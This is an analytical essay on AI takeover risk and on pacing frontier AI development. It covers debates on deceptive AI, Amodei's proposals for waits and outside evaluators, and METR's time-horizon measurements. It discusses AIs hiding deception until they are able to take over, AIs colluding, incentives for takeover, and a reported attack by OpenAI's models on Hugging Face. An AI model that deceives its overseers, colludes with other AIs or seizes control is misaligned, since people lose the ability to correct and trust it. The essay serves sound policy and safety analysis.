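| One AI acting alone | Possibly, by keeping power widely distributed and defences strong |
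| Several AIs working together | Harder, because the defences against one AI may consist of other AIs |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | Harder still, because keeping them from communicating is not enough |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with one before the next acts |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over. But a company may need a superintelligent AI to protect its network from a superintelligent hacker, and an army may need AI to face another army that has it. Power would then pass to AI systems as a group, even if no single system held much. If one began a revolt, others might join without having planned it together, because they expected it to succeed and wanted a share of the gains.

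Yudkowsky objects to the plan of balancing AIs against one another because he expects superintelligent AIs to negotiate a deal that suits all of them and doesn't include sparing humans. He also says that people would still have only one chance to try such a plan, just as an aeroplane still has weight when its wings hold it up.

The second answer is right but doesn't show how likely the plan is to fail. The first assumes that people can't align any of the AIs. If some of them cared about humans, they would have a reason to reject or expose the deal, so the reply is much stronger for someone who expects alignment to work at least sometimes.

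### How much earlier failures can teach

Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of slow takeoff, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he says Yudkowsky often treats this as if people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures.

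Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that he had never denied this, and that the important question is whether people will learn enough. His example is the Mars Observer, a spacecraft NASA launched in September 1992. NASA had earlier missions to learn from, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment on Earth. It still lost contact with the craft after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked through a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had fully reproduced those months in space, and NASA understood its spacecraft far better than anyone understands today's AI.

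The alignment researcher Sam Marks answered that this leaves a disagreement about quantities. Marks thinks that work with weaker AI can substantially lower the chance of catastrophe. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how closely those systems resemble the dangerous ones. An example from spaceflight can't settle these questions for AI, though experiments on current models may help.

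The danger depends largely on when AI starts to deceive people. If it starts while it is still weak, researchers can catch it and try out remedies. If it starts only when it is much better than human experts, people will first have had help from very capable, honest AI. The dangerous case is that AI becomes willing to deceive people at about the level of capability where it could defeat them, and there is no obvious reason why the two should coincide.

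A commenter on Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that AI may learn to hide its deception long before it could take over. Suppose that on some scale of capability an AI begins to deceive people at 20, hides it reliably from 40 and could take over at 100. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, researchers have 3.6 months to catch deceptive AI. For almost five months after that, they have to trust that their remedies still work. They might not, because an AI that is bad at hiding its deception may differ in other ways from one that is good at it.

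Barak doubts this would happen. An AI would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Each generation would also have to care so much about a later takeover by its successors that it never acted on its own aims. This is a good objection to a long, flawless deception, and the attack on Hugging Face is consistent with it.

Yudkowsky has another reason to expect late surprises. If deception appears midway through the sequence of alignment problems, about half the problems will first appear in AI that can already deceive people about them. Researchers could create some of these problems early in a laboratory, but for this to work, according to *AGI Ruin*, they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked later.

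Christiano thinks this changes the odds very little. He argues that if people fail to solve deception, they lose regardless of the later problems, and if they solve it, they can study those problems openly. His reply holds as long as the solution to deception keeps working as AI becomes more capable. If it stopped working without anyone noticing, people would be studying the later problems with an AI that was lying to them.

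Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. This supports Yudkowsky's side. Christiano expects it to make the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

### Crossing the threshold gradually

Christiano disputes the third premise as well. He doesn't see a point at which developers would have to apply methods that work on weak AI directly to a vastly more intelligent system. They can keep training as intelligence gradually rises, so each system differs only a little from the last. He also prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness, those humans would probably have stayed friendly across the whole range of human behaviour today,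 though the process might break down far beyond that range.

Yudkowsky answers that moving gradually from one set of conditions to another doesn't make them the same. *Irretrievability* uses the fall of France in 1940 as an example. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. It left the forested Ardennes less protected because commanders expected an invading army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. German units crossed the border one after another, but too fast for France to rebuild its defences between the first unit and the next.

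France's problem was that it responded too slowly, an explanation Christiano could accept. Gradual progress is useful if people can correct each error before the next step makes it worse. A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes the whole problem as a system going off course faster than its controller can steer it back. If that is right, more time between models would help a great deal, because people could learn more from each one before building the next.

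Time would help less if an AI's incentives changed abruptly while its abilities grew smoothly. Suppose a takeover needed 50 separate steps to go right. An AI that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would have an 8% chance overall, so it would usually do better to cooperate. At 99% per step its chance would be 61%, and at 99.9% it would be 95%. A developer could see steady, modest gains in reliability while the AI lost most of its reason to behave well. A badly aligned AI's good behaviour at 95% would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was more reliable, though the change in incentives would not make a well-aligned AI dangerous.

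This is a reason to take the third premise seriously but not to treat it as certain. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a critical review, finds the case plausible even without a sudden jump in capability but sees no argument that makes it certain. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes compares Soares's claim with the opposite claim that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. He thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of human supervision, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

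Soares expects models to get better at answering moral questions before the turn, so he doesn't count such improvement as evidence against his view. He also thinks most of the evidence that could have warned people is already available. Sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late, which he admits is an awkward feature of his view. A real technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI reaching certain high levels of ability without a turn. He has not specified those levels, which makes his prediction hard to test in time.

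### Using weaker AI to check stronger AI

Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. People would not have to trust everything the AI produced, because in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A mathematician can often check in a day a proof that took years to discover.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is either too weak to help much with alignment or too intelligent to trust. Barak objects that this leaves out everything in between, such as a model that is excellent at finding errors in research but poor at planning a takeover.

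Barak's objection is convincing for research that people can test directly, such as a new way to detect a known kind of lie. It is less convincing for the claim that a method will keep working on a much more capable AI, because the decisive test comes only once the AI is capable enough to be dangerous. Good advice also helps only if companies follow it. Kokotajlo reports that in several war games at the AI Futures Project, slightly superhuman AIs warned their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation. The chief executives told them to go ahead anyway, because rivals would not wait.

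### The case for a long halt

Someone who accepts all three premises has little reason to rely on gradual releases or warning shots, since neither produces evidence from systems above the dangerous level. A responsible scaling commitment would help only if the developer were prepared to stop indefinitely. The remaining option is to stay below that level until people understand AI much better.

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if the leading developers all stopped, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere on Earth. He expected that two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too.

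The 2025 book proposes something close to that. Under an international treaty, countries would jointly monitor the computing power that can train advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit, so that nobody could keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods and want governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if necessary. Yudkowsky titled an April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

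The ban on research exists because more efficient training would weaken a limit on chips, as it weakens the computing thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53. If efficiency tripled each year, then after ten years a developer could match a banned model with about 1/59,000 of the computing power.

Acting on this view would do great harm if any of its premises were wrong. People would wait longer for useful technology, including medicines, and governments would have to watch computing far more closely than they do now. A review of the book on the legal website Lawfare calls its thesis unproven, with open questions about how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (Shlegeris, 2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris praises the book's explanation of the basic risk but thinks it ignores crucial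 counterarguments and makes poor recommendations.

### Agreeing to stop, and knowing when to start again

A halt has to begin before anyone crosses the dangerous level. Its supporters think there will never be conclusive evidence that the level is near, so they can't wait for it. If Anyone Builds It, the book's website, advises people to respond to the warnings they already have. On this view, the adaptation window is open now but could close without anyone realising it at the time.

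Two years would barely be enough for a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature in July 1968, and countries had already spent years negotiating it. At that speed, governments would have four months to agree on a text. With only six months, the United States and China might still agree to stop their largest training runs, but probably without reliable inspections, so each would have to trust the other. With under six weeks, governments could use only the powers they already had over data centres on their own territory, and a project abroad could continue.

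Christiano notes that countries have often failed to cooperate even when the danger was obvious and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Still, in 2022 he thought governments were far more likely to restrict powerful computers through ordinary politics than Yudkowsky's very low estimate of humanity's chances implied.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* objects that a ban on AI is itself a plan with only one chance. This is partly true. The world could not recover if a secret project built a misaligned superintelligence, but if a treaty collapsed before anyone had crossed the dangerous level, countries could negotiate another one.

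It is harder to say how a halt would end. MIRI wants it to last at least until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. But if the second and third premises are right, a perfect record of tests on weaker AI would not justify that agreement. Scientists would need a theory of how AI systems think that could predict what a more capable system would do. They could work on this theory during the halt, and some people hope to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem.

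Even a good theory would leave some risk, as the loss of the Mars Observer shows, so the halt would never end if governments waited for certainty. Yudkowsky's standard from 2022, less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, requires far less than certainty, but governments would need some way to estimate that chance. They would also have to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone alive. A treaty that left this open could break down as soon as one country decided that it knew enough to end the halt.

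## Slowing development to create time

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more capable AI until scientists understand it much better. Many people inside the AI companies prefer *pacing*, a milder measure that deliberately limits the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. They treat the length of the adaptation window as something people can choose. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a danger two doublings ahead is about seven months away. At half that speed, it is more than fourteen months away. Pacing can't help with dangers that models already pose, or with open weights that people have already downloaded.

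### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They want this effort because the tools don't exist and no company or country wants to slow down alone.

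The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic, among them Dario Amodei. In the comments beneath the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing will work only if it is international, and warns that a bad version could make things worse.

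These people have seen results that outsiders haven't, so their worry is useful evidence about the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence that their employers will slow down, since a company gives up almost nothing by asking a government to develop an option.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees that the tools are missing. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the statement, argues that the US government could require American companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation, and that preparation would mainly make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

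### Why Amodei changed his mind

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can use them to learn how misalignment arises and to test ways to prevent it.

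Two developments over the summer persuaded Amodei that this work needed more time. AI had begun to improve much faster, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. Then OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a group of agents with the same misalignment but greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

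Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies' safeguards are adequate, and the public would have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI. He had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves too slowly.

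His argument explains why a year is worth more now than it was in 2023. But it also implies that a year gained later might be worth more still, because next year's models will be more like the dangerous ones and will help more with the research. The AI Futures Project makes this point too, and would like most of the slowdown to come late, when the risk is highest. Nobody knows exactly when that will be, so a government that waits for the best moment to slow development may miss it.

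### Evaluators, waits and thresholds

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China.

The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A company's promise to go slowly means little if nobody outside it can check its pace. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. Anthropic has already let in staff from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic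 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as releases. The law would also require evaluators inside the companies.

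The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without any human understanding the result. He would still let companies use AI for small parts of AI research, such as filtering data, as they have for years. After a company trained a significantly more capable frontier model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

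Finally, the government could control the pace of development directly. It could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. With thresholds, a company that solves its safety problems sooner can move ahead sooner.

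Anthropic has begun a smaller version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. The company wants to use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others.

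Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), using a model of AI progress to compare the dates of later milestones with and without each delay.

| Measure | Length | Doublings in that time, at 3.6 months each | Lifland's median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | 0.13 | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
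| Proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 0.55 to 0.82 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | At least 6 weeks | At least 0.38 | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the legal wait are very uncertain. The estimates for both waits also assume that companies apply the wait to every new model, not just the next one.

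### Work that continues during a wait

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the training delay, yet Lifland estimates that it slows progress several times as much. Anthropic has postponed a single training run but not its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, so the run that starts in January may well produce a better model than the one planned for November. The wait, in contrast, keeps researchers from using the best model for 14 days each time a new one is trained.

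A wait doesn't stop research either. People and older models continue it, with tools that are always a little out of date. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic can also use the new model immediately for safety and security work.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, reaches a different figure because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of Claude, so six waits of 14 days add 84 days. He calls this hopelessly inadequate and describes his assumptions as generous to Amodei. Lifland's four weeks is a third of his figure, though it measures the delay to a different milestone.

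If the wait in the proposed law applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could avoid it by training a series of models, each slightly better than the last. Lifland's estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement.

A wait also gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor, a benefit these estimates don't measure. OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that Astra had reached its Critical level. A 14-day wait would have ended 11 days before that, while a 60-day wait would have left 35 days to choose and carry out a remedy. Anthropic's wait is therefore probably too short to catch a subtle fault, though it is long enough to catch an obvious one, such as a model that tries to escape during its first week.

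The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer lag, in which companies would wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. At the newer pace, the time horizon doubles 2.5 times in nine months, so the models doing the research would have less than a fifth of the frontier's time horizon. The public would probably get each new model before its developer could use it for research, which would make it harder for a company to pull far ahead in secret. The rule would have little effect if AI did not speed up research much, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near might accept it.

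Another of its options is to limit how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company could keep earning money from its existing models. However, fixed shares would create most of the extra time early on, while models are still fairly weak, and less near the end, when time would be more useful.

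### One or two extra years, or many

By Lifland's estimates, the legal wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by at most five months, which is less time than Amodei asks for. To gain even one year, he would need at least seven more months from other measures. Most of that time would have to come from thresholds or limits on computing power, for which he has set no figures.

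Lifland doubts that even two extra years would be enough. He does not think people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

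He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. In September Amodei wrote that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, and in November he wrote that people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices. A risk can be greatly reduced without becoming very small, as a worked example from the AI Futures Project shows. It supposes that AI would have a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if development went ahead at full speed, and that careful American regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

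Neither side can show how long alignment will take, because nobody has solved it and research rarely finishes on schedule. If a government planned for two years and needed ten, it would have to extend the slowdown when companies were most impatient to end it. Lifland's approach has the opposite risk, since people could give up years of benefits for a problem that proves easier than he expects. An agreement could address this by scheduling regular reviews and stating beforehand what evidence would justify going faster.

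### Who benefits from a slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, sees the proposed law as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that assessments and audits cost about the same for a company of any size, so Anthropic can afford them but a start-up can't. He also argues that they would not suit the many small, customised models that businesses use.

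Amodei's outline partly answers Sacks's objection by covering only companies at or near the frontier. If it stays that narrow, most start-ups have little to fear. But VandeHei and Allen point out that smaller models are risky too, especially ones that people can download and modify. Extending the law to those models would narrow the gap in protection but strengthen Sacks's objection.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had earlier asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company doesn't need permission to slow down on its own, but rivals can overtake it if it does, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

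Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explains why Anthropic might disagree. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stops and nobody follows, the risk of a bad outcome doubles from 20% to 40%. But if stopping had an even chance of persuading everyone else to stop too, and nobody then built dangerous AI, the overall chance of a good outcome would again be 80%. Whether Anthropic should stop therefore depends heavily on how much influence it has, and on whether its 80% estimate is too optimistic because the company is judging itself.

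Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, objects to the leading company policing itself. Anthropic chose the length of its wait, describes its measures as experiments, and will decide in January whether its progress is good enough. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost it much. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

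Faking a pause would be very risky for a company with thousands of employees, any of whom might expose it, and moving more than 100 people to safety work is a real sacrifice. Still, Karpf's objection is a good reason to prefer a law, which Amodei also wants. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects more broadly to Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that a successful, careful company pushes its rivals to be careful too. Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify speeding up everyone.

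A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 10 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.13 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could easily expect a reduction of that size, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible or that the extra time would be wasted would not.

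The delay might also be shorter than it looks. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if, for instance, rushing caused an accident so bad that governments banned useful systems for years.

### China's lead time and China's suspicion

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans slowed down alone, they could lose their whole lead before gaining the one to two years he wants. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind public American ones in December, although the companies also have stronger models they have not released.

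Slower American progress and tighter export controls would both lengthen America's lead over China. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, by training on their answers or possibly by stealing their weights and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to copy, so the AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to slow China too. Amodei wants tighter export controls and, Mowshowitz reports, supports three bills meant to restrain China. Together these changes might stretch the lead to a year or two, but almost certainly not to the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

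But export controls make an agreement harder to reach. A Chinese official might well suspect that the United States is using safety as an excuse to stay ahead permanently, since it asks China to slow down while denying it chips. China might also doubt American promises, because it can't see what happens inside American companies. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, a visible sacrifice that would show good faith. Amodei wants to keep the controls and negotiate from a position of strength. In his November essay he welcomes a more modest step, a hotline through which the two countries can tell each other about AI incidents. This could build some trust, but it wouldn't let either side check the other's training runs.

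### The time needed to agree and to check

Companies found it easy to endorse pacing in principle. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories backed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's first essay on 12 September. They signed the White House Accord later that month. But there was still no new law when Amodei published his second essay, eleven weeks after the first. Eleven weeks is about 0.7 of a doubling, which is more than a 60-day wait is meant to cover.

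The companies also want to limit different things. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should become. A wait between models would address Amodei's concern without limiting how capable AI eventually becomes, while a cap on capability would still let companies race until they reached it.

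They would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI has begun to share its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Reece thinks OpenAI wants Anthropic to do the same. A single number is easy to compare, but a company might find ways to make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity much.

Compliance is hardest to check when research has more than one use. To enforce a wait, an evaluator has to look at what a model is doing and decide whether the work will make future models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, so Anthropic's exemption for safety would be difficult to police. The project suggests that companies publish nearly all the code and results produced with the computing power they set aside for safety. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as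 safety work, because its competitors would get the results too.

The later a slowdown starts, the less time it adds. Suppose a danger will arrive when models reach a certain level of ability, and people then cut the speed of progress in half:

new window = time already used + 2 × time remaining

If the window is two years, a law that took a year to pass and then halved the speed of development would extend it to three. That would be enough time to train evaluators and perhaps to negotiate with China. The main danger would be that the law came too late or that other countries ignored it. The new Congress that meets in January could start on such a law soon, since the leader of the incoming Democratic House majority has called AI regulation a top priority.

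If the window is six months, a slowdown that begins after four months extends it only to eight months. An international agreement would be the first measure to fail, followed by a new law, and companies would have to rely on evaluators they had already let in and waiting periods they had already adopted. If the window is under six weeks, halving the speed after four weeks adds at most two weeks, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would take up at least a third of the original window. A full temporary stop would be more useful than a slowdown and simpler to check. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, so that any training run would break the rule.

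## How fast AI is improving, and whether it will speed up

How much time a slowdown would add, and whether anyone needs that time, depends on how fast AI would improve otherwise. By the best-known measure, METR's time horizon, progress has sped up. It may speed up much more once AI systems do most AI research, or a shortage of computing power may hold it back.

### Finding the 50% point

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

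METR measured the length of most tasks by timing skilled people it paid to do them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. METR used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. People made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

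chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, it would complete about two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

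A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

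Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models against their release dates. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days).

### From seven months to 3.6

The trend has since become steeper, partly because the set of tasks changed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured some of the models again. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same, but their estimated horizons changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, for instance, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

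In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR could check.

The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and grew to 27 hours over the next 20 months. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This rate can differ from METR's figure because the one-hour estimate comes from the old tasks and the 27-hour estimate from the new ones, and because METR fitted a trend to many models, while this calculation uses only the first and last. Over the same 20 months, doubling every 3.6 months would have raised the horizon to about 47 hours, and doubling every seven months, the older pace, would have raised it to about seven.

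Comparing estimates from different task sets can even make progress seem to slow down. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Growth from 12 hours to 27 by November would mean a doubling time of almost eight months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon has since doubled every four months or less if the true figure was at the bottom of that range, and has shrunk if it was at the top.

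The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, since some tasks had few successful attempts or none. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. But METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would distort the times for long tasks more than for short ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

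The change in pace matters for planning. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in September 2027.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR also says in the full title of its November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that its time horizon is long, but not how long. Before METR added the new tasks, it described any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

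Longer tasks are expensive to time. When METR updated its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the attempts in the original study took. Evaluating a single model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and two weeks would be a third of a six-week adaptation window.

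METR can't score some important abilities automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago it rated models' designs "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

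In their 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as unclear goals or a need to coordinate with others in real time. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, but models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

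Later evidence is less clear. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use rewards to train models, so the acceleration may not carry over to other work. Naam, whose comparison with data from inside OpenAI found much slower growth, reports an even larger gap for the most capable models. At 80% success, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its real work. One objection is that some of the tasks OpenAI's staff set may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no model can succeed at 80%. That could explain a short horizon, but not slow growth by itself.

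METR's trend is therefore good evidence that AI is improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers. It is weaker evidence about research judgement, which AI would need before it could run AI research on its own.

### When AI does the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether recursive self-improvement could keep speeding up progress after that point without more computer chips. The easiest discoveries usually come first, so each improvement may take more work than the one before.

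The outcome depends on a number called *r*. Suppose the quality of AI software grows as the total amount of research done so far, raised to the power *r*:

software quality = (cumulative research)^r

To double software quality, researchers then have to multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r). The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research, and twice as good software does it twice as fast, the time for the next doubling is:

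time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

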